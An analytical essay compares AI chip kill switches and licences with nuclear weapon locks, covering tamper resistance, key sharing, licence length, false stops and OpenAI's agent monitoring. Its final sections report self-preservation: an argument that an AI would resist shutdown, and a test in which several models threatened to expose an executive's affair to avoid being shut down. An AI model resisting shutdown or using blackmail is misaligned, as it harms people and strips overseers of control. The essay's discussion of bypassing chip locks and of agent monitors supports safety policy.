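Miotti wants Britain to have a switch for the sake of its sovereignty, but other countries could object on the same grounds to a switch that the United States controls. Castro argues in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that licensed chips would make foreign buyers fear that Washington could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters. He notes that American officials worry about China disabling connected cars and port cranes in the United States, so they should expect other countries, including close allies, to worry about American chips too. He also thinks the controls would make American chips more expensive and less attractive than those of foreign competitors.

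The later order to Anthropic makes the fear Castro expressed in 2024 easier to take seriously. An American department acted on disputed facts, and users around the world lost access. That order affected a service run by an American company, but a licence check in the chip would extend the same kind of power to hardware that foreign companies had bought and installed in their own buildings.

Misuse at home is a related concern. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the Act to deal with an emergency immediately, and that the Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also expected companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The June order is only one episode and can't confirm his predictions, but it does show that an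 administration may use a broad power before anyone has agreed on the standard for using it.

The usual reply is that no single government or official has to hold the authority. Suppose five countries each have one key and three must sign each renewal. The United States, as one of the five, could neither stop a cluster nor keep one running on its own. The same approach could restrain officials within a country. If a minister and a judge each had a key, and either signature was enough to keep a chip running, the chip would stop only if both refused.

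Sharing authority is difficult because the United States wants licences partly so that it can act alone. In Castro's example, if an Indian company bought 10,000 licensed chips and passed them on to a Chinese firm, the chipmaker or the American government could refuse to renew the licences. If renewal instead needed signatures from three of five countries, Washington could block it only if two others also refused. It could keep a veto by requiring all five signatures, but then the other four countries would each have one too. Sharing authority can therefore answer Castro's objection, but only if the United States gives up some of the control that made licensing attractive as a way to enforce its export rules.

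Rival states have accepted devices that neither side controlled alone. Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia cryptographer who helped create PALs, also worked on monitoring for nuclear test-ban treaties, according to *nuclear arming codes* (Gilmore, 2014). His protocols let each country place sensors in the other's territory. The host could be sure that a sensor reported only what the treaty allowed, and the owner could be sure that the host had not tampered with it. But these sensors could only report, and a country that accepts a foreign instrument that detects explosions may still refuse one that can switch off its computers.

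Shared keys also don't prevent other ways of forcing a shutdown. The Commerce Department didn't need a chip key to stop Anthropic's models, because it could give orders to the company. And if the chipmaker secretly kept a complete copy of the private key, or built in a second key, a government with power over the chipmaker could keep chips running after the other keyholders had refused. Other countries would need a way to check that the chips accepted only the shared keys.

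## Resisting tampering

Sharing keys among several countries makes it harder for one of them to open a lock improperly. It doesn't stop someone from bypassing the lock, just as a longer combination doesn't stop a burglar from drilling through the back of a safe.

PAL designers regarded bypassing the lock as harder to prevent than guessing the code. They could easily make guessing very slow by adding digits to the code. Strengthening a weapon's casing and wiring is more difficult, and an attacker who has the weapon can choose where to start. One weapons designer said that bypassing a PAL should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

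### From a buried switch to a protective skin

The designers first put the lock deep inside the weapon, because someone who understood the circuits could wire around a lock that was easy to reach. They also disguised the switch so that an intruder without the weapon's manual would have trouble working out what it did, though both measures mainly delay tampering.

Their second defense was the limit on wrong tries. If a Category D weapon, with its six valid codes, disables itself after five errors, a thief guessing at random has about one chance in 33,000 of unlocking it first. The limit largely protects against guessing, but it doesn't stop a thief who bypasses the code input.

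The third answer came from the Livermore laboratory, where scientists set out in 1961 to make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL, rather than build an indestructible lock. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), date the first successful demonstration to 1964 and say that Category D and F PALs use this approach. In some weapons, a protective skin surrounds the PAL or the entire weapon, and breaking through it automatically causes damage that only the weapons plant can repair.

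Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even a thief with a set of drawings and the technical ability of an American national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. This is a strong claim, since those laboratories designed the weapons. Nobody can check it from open sources, because the design details are classified and no results of attempts to break in are public. In 1976 Admiral Gerald Miller had told Congress, more cautiously, that PALs were there to "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation, although many weapons still had older locks at the time. The belief Stein and Feaver reported also depends heavily on the skin, because someone who got through it without setting off the response might find the lock behind it much easier to bypass.

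The principle is sound, even if the claim is too strong. A device doesn't have to be unbreakable if breaking into it destroys what the thief wants. Whether it does depends on the thief. A terrorist who wants a working bomb gets nothing from a disabled one, but a state with its own weapons plant might still have a use for the plutonium.

### What a break-in should destroy in a chip

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses four terms for protection against tampering, defined roughly as follows. This report adds the examples, which come from the nuclear record and from chip proposals.

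| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | Tampering costs more than some attackers can afford, but not all | A lock buried deep inside a weapon |
| Tamper-respondent | The device reacts when it detects tampering | A weapon that disables itself when someone breaches its skin |
| Tamper-evident | An inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has tampered | A seal that shows whether anyone has opened a case |
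| Tamper-proof | No relevant attacker has the means to succeed | Late PALs, if the published claim is true |

A chip thief wants computing power, so a tamper response modelled on the PAL has to take that away. The FlexHEG design, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), puts the AI chip and its guarantee processor in one enclosure. An attempt to open it would wipe all the secrets inside, including the private key with which the chip signs claims about its own use. Without the key, the chip could no longer produce reports that an inspector would accept, but it might still be able to train a model. The design therefore includes an optional second step, in which the chip permanently disables itself by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

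Petrie's embedded security blocks would have a similar effect without a self-destruct mechanism. Each block sits right beside the logic it controls, so a clumsy attempt to alter the block is likely to damage that logic too.

### One enclosure or thousands of blocks

An enclosure is easier to harden because its designers can concentrate their sensors and shielding on one boundary. They also have decades of experience with tamper-responsive modules, which manufacturers already sell for protecting cryptographic keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such modules. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM model was broken. It is unclear how well the four would withstand an attack by a state, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the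 current version of the standard does not explicitly cover such attacks.

AI chips are also harder to enclose than key-storage modules. They draw hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without creating a weak point in the boundary. It could surround one chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack. A larger enclosure means fewer boundaries to build and monitor, but replacing one faulty part may mean opening a boundary that protects dozens of others.

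A single guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. One remedy is to install three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree. That would protect against a flaw or backdoor in one of them, but a breach of their shared enclosure would still expose all three.

To defeat embedded blocks, an attacker has to disable every one of the thousands on a chip. If the chip has 10,000 blocks and he can disable each one without harming the logic beside it 99.9 per cent of the time, he ends up with a working chip only about once in 22,000 attempts. If his success rate per block is 99.99 per cent, he succeeds with about 37 per cent of chips. Thousands of blocks are therefore a much weaker defence against an extremely good attacker than against a fairly good one.

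The calculation may overstate how many blocks an attacker must defeat. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to get around every block and in another that disabling most of them would be necessary. The real number depends on how many faults the chip can tolerate before its results become useless. The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. If all 10,000 share a design mistake, an attacker who finds it may be able to defeat them all in the same way.

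The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion and expert engineers, but no state backing, that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It could spend up to $100,000 per chip. His more ambitious aim is to resist a state that possesses the chips and attacks them openly. Such a state might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, or have helped design or make the chips.

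Petrie's countermeasures rely mainly on the number, placement and variety of the blocks. Every route data can take through the chip should pass through several blocks, so that no useful work can avoid them. Some blocks should use different cryptography from the rest, and some ideally none at all, so that one discovery doesn't defeat every block. Auditors would check the final design and take apart a random sample of finished chips to look for changes made at the factory. Petrie would also add conventional protection such as an enclosure, so a manufacturer could use both approaches.

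All of this is analysis on paper, and real hardware could have weaknesses that a diagram doesn't show. Ansari prefers the enclosure for verifying international agreements, partly because the small blocks would be spread across the chip without a protective boundary.

### When the attacker owns the chip

A PAL protects a weapon from people who aren't supposed to have it, but a licensed chip may need protection from its lawful owner, who can keep it in his own building, control access to it and work on it undisturbed. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the attacker may be the user, whom chip security has traditionally protected.

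This reversal limits how far regulators can rely on the security features of existing processors. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on technology that protects data inside AMD's server processors, explains that its security depends on the company hosting the machine not physically attacking it. It reports that researchers have recently demonstrated practical physical attacks on current secure processors, and treats such attacks as outside these designs' guarantees. A licence check that relied on this technology alone would therefore protect poorly against a determined owner with physical access to the machine.

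The owner also has far more time than a thief. A PAL that resisted attack for six months would be very useful, because a government that had lost a bomb would spend those months searching for it. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip is in service for about three years. An owner who took six months to defeat its lock would still have two and a half years of unlicensed use. They think the industry's practice of replacing its products about every two years offers some protection, since each generation can fix the last one's flaws and force attackers to start again.

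Self-destruction is less of a deterrent to someone with spare chips. A thief with one stolen bomb can lose it through a single mistake, but a company with 10,000 chips can ruin 100 of them while learning to get past the lock and still have 99 per cent of its computing power.

An owner who finds a way to bypass one chip's protections may be able to repeat it on others. Suppose that finding a bypass costs $100 million and applying it costs $1,000 per chip. Unlocking one chip would cost just over $100 million, but unlocking 10,000 would cost an average of $11,000 each. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, therefore gives priority to stopping attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. An attack that takes a specialist laboratory a week per chip is much less worrying, because 10,000 chips would take one laboratory almost 200 years. A government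 can tolerate losing control of a few chips but not of a few bombs, which makes the chip designer's task easier in this respect than the PAL designer's.

Secrets that many chips share are especially risky. One proposal in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would derive a secret key from tiny physical variations in each enclosure. Damaging the enclosure would destroy the key, and the chip could then not decrypt the firmware it needs to run. But if every chip used the same firmware, an attacker would need only one decrypted copy to make all their chips work, and a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could supply it.

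The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) warns that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can bypass all its other security mechanisms. Ansari considers a backdoor added at this point a more serious threat from states than laboratory work on finished chips, because one change could affect an entire production run. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that a successful attack on one would work on only a fraction of the chips in use.

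Owners are also likely to resist buying expensive hardware that can destroy itself. The American government owned both the bombs and the locks, so it could decide for itself that losing a weapon was better than letting someone steal a working one. Chip buyers would be paying for a mechanism that could ruin their property for somebody else's benefit. A sealed enclosure also makes repairs harder, and its sensors might go off by mistake.

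Petrie and colleagues try to meet part of this objection by keeping the tamper response self-contained, with no connection that would let anyone trigger it remotely. This should reassure a country that fears an American official could destroy its data centres with a command, provided it can inspect the design. It doesn't help an owner worried about accidents.

A milder response would be for Petrie's blocks to reset their allowances to zero when they detected electrical interference. The chip would then stop until it received new licences, so an owner who had done nothing wrong would lose some working time but keep the chip. But an attacker would also keep the chip, and could try again whenever he could get another licence.

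### Seals and inspectors

Ansari argued in April 2026 that regulators should aim for tamper evidence instead of absolute tamper-proofing. For companies and well-funded groups without state backing, he argued, tampering only has to cost more than obeying the rules. States could defeat the protection on individual chips, but he thinks defeating it on thousands would be economically implausible. The priority against states is to ensure that their attacks leave traces. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections, seals and cameras to check whether states are diverting nuclear material.

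Seals and cameras would also be easier to introduce. They need no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery, and data centres typically have cameras already. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of tamper-evident chips as high, with a timescale of one to five years. By contrast, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem.

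The seals don't have to be perfect. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but an operator would have to defeat many of them to free enough chips for a large training run. Suppose the operator has tampered with 10 per cent of the chips in a data centre. If inspectors examine 50 chips at random and recognise only half of the tampered ones, they have about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If the operator has tampered with only 1 per cent, their chance falls to about 22 per cent, but that is only 100 chips in a data centre of 10,000.

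A seal would be almost useless as the main protection for a nuclear weapon, because an inspector might find it broken only after the weapon had gone off. It is more useful against a training run that lasts weeks or months, if inspectors visit often enough and someone acts on what they find. It would do little against an AI agent that can cause serious damage in an afternoon.

Inspectors also need a fallback for cases where the evidence is unclear. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), operators would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors could not adequately verify, and inspectors or other approved methods would confirm that it stayed off. The draft compares this with American meat production, where slaughter cannot proceed without government inspectors on site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap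 and Barten, 2026) adopts a similar system, in which inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. As a last resort, the operator could cut the power to the whole facility from a single point, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain reliable even when every method of checking the chips leaves some doubt.

This approach works only where inspectors can go. They can't check the seal on a smuggled chip if they don't know where the chip is, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have no known owner. Seals also do little to restrain a government that has decided to break an agreement openly. Stopping its chips without entering its territory would take a lock that an owner with a state's resources can't break, and engineers have yet to demonstrate one on an AI chip.

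## Preventing accidental triggering

Nuclear weapons and AI chips need protection against accidents as well as tampering. A nuclear weapon has to survive lightning, fires and plane crashes, and an AI chip has to cope with broken cables and faulty sensors. Engineers call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against an adversary "security". A PAL is a security device, while other parts of the weapon keep stray current away from the detonators in a fire.

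Safety and security need different designs because a thief can learn the right signal from a stolen manual and send it, whereas an accident such as a fire would produce it only by an extraordinary coincidence.

American designers work to two numerical targets for accidental nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, such as storage, the chance must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash, it must be below one in a million per accident. Under a separate goal, if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million.

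With 30,000 weapons, the first target would allow about a 1 in 33,000 chance that any of them would ever explode through an ordinary malfunction. Thirty accidents, each carrying the maximum risk allowed by the second target, would add about the same risk.

Designers can't crash a million bombs to confirm probabilities this small, so they rely heavily on analysis, which can be wrong. When they began to model weapon components in three dimensions, they found that their two-dimensional models had been dangerously misleading. The risk that an accidental explosion would scatter radioactive material, or even produce a nuclear yield, was apparently greater than they had thought.

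### Strong links and unique signals

The physicist Sidney Drell described in 1993 how modern American weapons are meant to reach the one-in-a-million target. Cases and barriers keep unintended energy away from the electrical parts critical for detonation. Power for arming can enter only through small openings, each covered by a strong link, a switch that stays open and blocks the power, even in a crash or fire, unless it receives one particular input. Tests and analysis gave designers confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. That isn't enough to meet the target, so the weapon has two, and both must close before it can arm.

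One strong link closes when an operator supplies a coded input. The other closes when sensors detect the right kind of flight.

A hot enough fire would eventually destroy the strong links, so the weak links have to fail first. A common weak link is a capacitor with parts that melt at a fairly low temperature. Once those parts melt, the weapon can't fire, even if the strong links later fail.

The operator's input is called a unique signal because nothing else in the weapon should produce anything like it. Closing a contact would be a poor choice of signal, since a loose piece of metal could do the same. One early design used a train of square electrical pulses from a wind-up device. Modern versions use 24 bits and lock up after one wrong bit. Some older versions used 47 bits and had a reset that allowed further tries.

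Random bits would match a 24-bit signal about once in 16.8 million tries. But damaged wiring doesn't produce random bits, so designers also have to choose a pattern it is unlikely to generate. They concluded that operators shouldn't enter the signal on a keyboard, because hexadecimal digits would be unsafe and people can't reliably type 24 ones and zeros. They suggested having the operator put a memory chip or bar code into a reader instead.

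The unique signal is usually unclassified. This is good evidence that it plays no part in security, since a PAL code would be useless if it were published. A thief who looked up the signal would still have to get past the PAL.

### Goldsboro, 1961

Weapons did not yet have this system on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The break-up pulled out one bomb's arming rods, just as a deliberate release would have. Its timer ran, its parachute opened, and its firing system produced a signal when it hit the ground. A low-voltage switch, which the crew had to set from the cockpit, was still in the safe position, so the bomb didn't explode. A Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that this one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe.

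Several of the bomb's safety devices at Goldsboro responded as designed to an accident that closely resembled a bombing run, although people often say that all but one of the devices failed. A single event could get past several devices, so the bomb had less protection than a count of them would suggest.

### When two barriers share a cause

If two strong links each fail in one accident in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one accident in a million, which meets the American target.

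If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from causes that defeat both, the chance of a shared failure is a tenth of one in 1,000, or one in 10,000. The other failures coincide less than once in a million accidents, which adds almost nothing. An accidental detonation is therefore about 100 times more likely than the designers intended.

Adding a third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help. Making shared failures rarer would help, but they would have to be very rare. Even if only one failure in 1,000 is shared, the chance that both barriers fail is about two in a million, twice the target.

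The strong links respond to different inputs, so an accident that reproduces the conditions of flight shouldn't also reproduce the operator's coded signal. This makes shared failures less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a fire can heat both links at once.

### Perimetr and the 1983 false alarm

Perimetr also relied on several conditions, but a single event might have satisfied two of them. If one nuclear weapon had gone off in Moscow, by accident or in a terrorist attack, the sensors would have correctly detected a nuclear explosion, and the blast and its electromagnetic pulse might have cut communications with the leadership. Both conditions would then have been met without a war, even though the checks had worked properly.

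An earthquake is a less likely cause because it could disturb seismic sensors and break cables but would not produce radiation or a flash of light. How much this matters depends on whether the system needed signals from more than one kind of sensor, which public accounts don't make clear.

The activation step gives good protection in peacetime, but its value over a longer period depends on when accidents happen. If the system is on for one week in 50 and dangerous accidents are spread evenly, activation cuts the risk of a mistaken launch by a factor of 50. If half of those accidents happen during that week, it cuts the risk only by half. The second case may be closer to the truth, because armed forces move weapons and raise their readiness in a crisis. Blair wrote that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly increased during crises.

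The crew's judgement would be a largely independent barrier only if the crew had a real choice and some information besides the sensor readings and the silent telephones.

A false warning could lead officials to give permission. On Podvig's account, they would normally give it after the early-warning system had detected a missile attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, before Perimetr had entered service, that system wrongly reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

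The same glare could explain all five reported launches, so five reports were not necessarily stronger evidence than one. Petrov could judge the warning better than the computers because he knew what an American attack would probably look like. He could also check the warning against radar, although missiles would have flown for some minutes before radar could detect them.

Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to launch, though he is sometimes credited with preventing a nuclear war on his own. He later said he hadn't been certain. Another officer might have passed the alarm on as genuine, so one success isn't much evidence of how reliable human judgement would be in general.

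### How long should a licence last?

The most common cause of a false stop would be a lost connection. A longer licence would reduce this risk but also delay a deliberate stop, and a simple model shows the size of both effects.

Suppose a data centre loses contact with the authorizer λ times a year, for an average of *m* hours each time. Assume outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are much longer. Let *T* be the number of hours a chip can run at full load on a full allowance. If the owner keeps the allowance topped up, the chip has *T* hours left at the start of each outage.

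The chip stops only if an outage lasts longer than *T*, which has a probability of e^(−*T*/*m*), so the expected number of false stops a year is λe^(−*T*/*m*). If the authorizer deliberately stops renewing, a chip at full load can run for up to *T* more hours. The results below assume four outages a year, averaging six hours each.

| Allowance | False stops a year | Average time between false stops | Longest wait for a deliberate stop |
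|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.5 | 8 months | 6 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.07 | 14 years | 1 day |
| 72 hours | 0.00002 | About 40,000 years | 3 days |

Each extra 14 hours of allowance makes false stops about ten times rarer. An operator who would accept one false stop in a century needs an allowance of only about 36 hours. On these assumptions, the operator has little reason to choose a licence that lasts for weeks.

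Much of this depends on frequent renewal. If the owner waits until a licence has almost run out before renewing it, an outage may begin when the chip has only minutes left. A 24-hour licence then leads to about one false stop a year instead of one every 14 years. Hourly renewals would largely solve this, but they require more signatures. For a million chips with 10,000 security blocks each, the authorizer would have to produce about 2.8 million signatures a second, compared with 116,000 for daily renewals.

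The exponential distribution may also understate how often long outages happen. Suppose there are still four outages a year, but one in 100 is caused by a disaster, such as a flood or a cut undersea cable, and lasts ten days on average. With a 72-hour allowance, false stops then happen about once every 34 years. That is still rare, but more than 1,000 times the rate in the table.

A backup connection can be more useful than a longer licence. Petrie suggests satellite links for emergencies. If a satellite link cut the average outage from six hours to three, a 24-hour allowance would lead to a false stop about once every 750 years, without further delaying a deliberate stop. The backup has to be independent of the main connection, because two cables in the same trench can fail together.

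Power cuts are a separate problem, because even a brief one resets the allowance of Petrie's blocks to zero. If a storm cuts both the power and the network, the blocks can't get a new licence until the network returns, however long the previous licence was.

The figures in the table apply to one site. A thousand data centres with 24-hour allowances would have about 73 false stops a year in total. If these happened at different times, operators could often move urgent work elsewhere. A failure at the authorizer would be much worse, because all the data centres could run out of licences at about the same time.

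Safeguards can cause shared failures of this kind. OpenAI has described an outage that began after a circuit breaker paused some scheduling operations for its models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. After the breaker was released, the changes all took effect at once and took out of service several inference engines, the systems that run the models. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

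### Malicious triggering and lost keys

The licence-length formula covers only accidents, because an attacker who wants to shut down a data centre can block its connection for longer than *T*, whatever *T* is. A longer licence still gives the operator more time to find another route.

An attacker who can forge a kill signal may be able to stop every chip almost immediately. A system of expiring licences has no stop command to forge, so the attacker has to prevent renewals, for example by blocking the network, disabling the licensing service or destroying the signing keys.

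Petrie says that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, because the matching public keys are part of the chips' circuitry and nobody could replace them. He recommends encrypted backups in several places, dedicated hardware to protect the keys, and strict control over access to the sites. However, each backup is another copy that someone could steal. A thief could issue unlimited licences, unless using the keys required a quorum of keyholders.

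Petrie would also use different keys for different batches of chips. If there were ten equal batches, losing one batch's key would permanently disable only a tenth of the chips, and theft of that key would compromise only a tenth. But the authorizer would have ten keys to look after, so it would be more likely to lose at least one.

Tamper sensors can cause false stops too. If each of Petrie's interference detectors reset its block's allowance by mistake only once in 100,000 years, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a mistaken reset about every ten years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have almost three a day. If the network was working, the owner could recover from each reset by getting a new licence for the affected block. A sensor that permanently destroys the chip would have to be far more reliable.

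An attacker could also set off the sensors deliberately. Nuclear designers had a similar concern about the protective skin on some weapons, which can detect X-rays that an intruder might use to see inside. An exploding nuclear weapon releases much of its energy as X-rays, so an enemy might be able to make a warhead disable itself by detonating another one at a distance. The skin therefore has to respond to an intruder without letting an enemy disable the weapon this way.

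### Is a kill switch itself a vulnerability?

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company says the uses of its processors include medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It argues that good security has several layers, so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and that a kill switch would deliberately create such a weakness, one the owner could not control.

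Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read protected messages. Security researchers found serious flaws in it. The best known, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. An equivalent flaw in a chip's off-switch would cause a missed stop, whereas Nvidia mainly worries that outsiders could cause a false stop.

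CAIS Action Fund replies that the location checks in the Chip Security Act are nothing like the Clipper Chip, because they would need only a software update and could not read a customer's data, slow a chip or disable it. This is a good answer for location checks, but it doesn't apply to proposals such as Foster's, whose purpose is to stop chips that lack a licence.

Petrie's design addresses part of the objection to licences. It has no backdoor for officials, the chip stores no secret that would let a hacker forge a licence, and nobody can send it an off command. A hacker who stole the signing key could use it to keep chips running but not to turn them off. Licensing proposals are also mainly about AI chips in data centres, so they needn't affect Nvidia's processors in hospital scanners.

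But Nvidia's point about single weaknesses still applies to the licensing service and its keys. Thousands of separate blocks on a chip don't help if they all depend on one authorizer that can go offline. Petrie thinks manufacturers can manage flaws in the blocks themselves with the methods they already use for other circuits, though none has yet tried this with his blocks.

Nvidia has accepted some forms of outside control. It had defended software features as optional and controlled by the user, but the tracking it now requires of some overseas cloud companies will support Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that in September 2026 Nvidia also launched Sentry, a hardware-level product that monitors AI agents and quarantines those that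 exceed their limits. Neither is a remote switch for the whole chip, so Nvidia can accept both without contradicting its main objection.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Someone has to decide how to respond when an alarm might be false and there isn't time to be sure. Petrov treated his doubtful warning as false, so no missiles were launched. OpenAI's rule for its AI agents is to treat a doubtful alarm as real, but this also favours the less drastic outcome.

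Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the agent's actions and available reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

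The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want the agent to continue. This makes sense if a needless pause costs much less than a missed attack. For example, if a pause costs $100,000 and an attack would cost $100 million (both invented figures), pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 0.1 per cent. The responders could be fairly confident that an alarm was false and still be right to pause.

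Half an hour may still be too long. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding concerning activity, so the two periods together could give an agent about an hour. The company told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, an hour's delay would have been acceptable in that case, but the company made this assessment of its own system in hindsight.

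The procedure also depends on people responding to the alert as the company expects. If nobody does, the rule alone does not stop the agent. A dead-man's switch would pause it after 30 minutes unless someone had cleared the alarm. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to Axios. That would remove the delay, but also the chance for a person to recognise a false alarm before the shutdown.

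In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service for stopping jobs on its research systems. Before an inference engine runs a model for a job, it checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone orders a stop, the job can continue for at most 35 seconds, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to stored permissions, which reduce the number of checks the service handles.

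Control Room therefore works much like an expiring licence with an allowance of about 35 seconds. In the earlier model, with four outages a year averaging six hours, an allowance this short would cause almost four false stops a year. That rate may be acceptable for a company's own research, where a mistaken stop mainly wastes staff time and computing power, but it might well be too high for businesses that rely on AI every day. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a switch used too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm.

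## Where the nuclear comparison fails

A nuclear weapon that stays locked by mistake on an ordinary day does no harm, because governments keep these weapons idle for decades and hope never to unlock them. Companies buy AI chips to run them day and night, so a mistaken stop nearly always interrupts something.

### Permission that keeps running out

An authorization system has to be more reliable if it is used continuously. Suppose each authorization has a one in 10,000 chance of failing. That might be tolerable for a PAL, since a crew might need to unlock a weapon in earnest only once. A chip with one-day licences needs about 1,800 renewals in five years. If failures are independent and nobody can retry, the chance that at least one renewal fails is about 17 per cent. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, about one chip would stop every day.

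Frequent retries solve much of this problem if the chip keeps some allowance in reserve. Refineries and chemical plants, whose shutdown systems Feldgoise and colleagues compare with AI kill switches, are also a closer precedent than weapons. They run continuously and their owners lose money as soon as they stop, but they still have emergency shutdown systems.

Stopping AI would harm some users more than others. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can afford to use a wide range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few models.

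### When stopping is the dangerous choice

If a hospital relied on AI to monitor patients, or a grid operator relied on it to balance supply and demand, a sudden stop could kill people. A chip designer can't decide in advance whether running or stopped is the safe state, because the same chip might train a model one month and help run a hospital the next.

Part of the answer is to allow partial shutdowns. California published a plan for this in November 2026, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. A developer would have to prepare separate procedures for halting training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to a system. The state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company couldn't or wouldn't act, and would order a complete shutdown only as a last resort. An order would stay in force while the courts heard any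 appeal.

Halting training first makes sense when the worry is a new model, since few outsiders depend on an unfinished one. It would not stop an agent that is already loose, because that agent runs on a finished model. An agent that needs little computation might also carry on slowly if chips were cut to 1 per cent of their normal speed, as in RAND's licensing scheme.

Exempting essential services creates another gap. If hospitals, grids and similar users had 5 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, an exemption would leave about a million chips running. A company that wanted to evade a shutdown would try to move its work onto those chips, and an AI system might do the same. Giving essential users longer licences limited to particular workloads would be safer than a permanent exemption, but enforcing those limits would need more complicated hardware.

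The better long-term reply is that essential services should be able to manage without AI for a while, as hospitals manage without grid electricity. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, recommend fail-safe mechanisms for power grids, stock markets and supply chains. They had in mind failures that AI systems cause, but much of the same preparation would help if AI became unavailable. The preparation has to come early, because hospital staff who have forgotten how to work by hand can't relearn it during an emergency.

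### A lock with an opponent inside

PAL designers worried about thieves, soldiers and allied governments. Chip designers also have to worry about the chip's owner. An AI system running on the chip might work against the lock too, which a warhead cannot do. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so a capable one might resist shutdown simply to finish its work, even without malice or consciousness.

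The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a formal version of this argument. Thorstad (2026) sets it out and criticises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In a simplified form, *g* is the chance that someone shuts the system down if it doesn't interfere, and *f* is the smaller chance if it does. *U* is how good the system expects the outcome to be if it keeps running, and *P* is how good it expects the outcome to be if it is shut down. Interfering then improves its expected outcome by (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*), which is positive whenever *U* is greater than *P*.

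Thornley proves his result from weaker assumptions, but one of them is that the system doesn't care whether it has interfered. If it regards interference itself as bad, by an amount *c*, it will interfere only when the gain exceeds *c*. With *g* at 0.5, *f* at 0.1 and a difference of 10 between the outcomes, the gain is 4, so any *c* above 4 keeps it from interfering. Much therefore depends on whether developers can reliably train a system to regard interference as bad. Thorstad also objects that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of those goals.

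### What the tests and incidents show

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts the best-known test, which put 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other companies in a fictional company's email system. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. When the researchers left the models no other way to reach their assigned goal, several threatened to reveal the affair unless the shutdown was called off.

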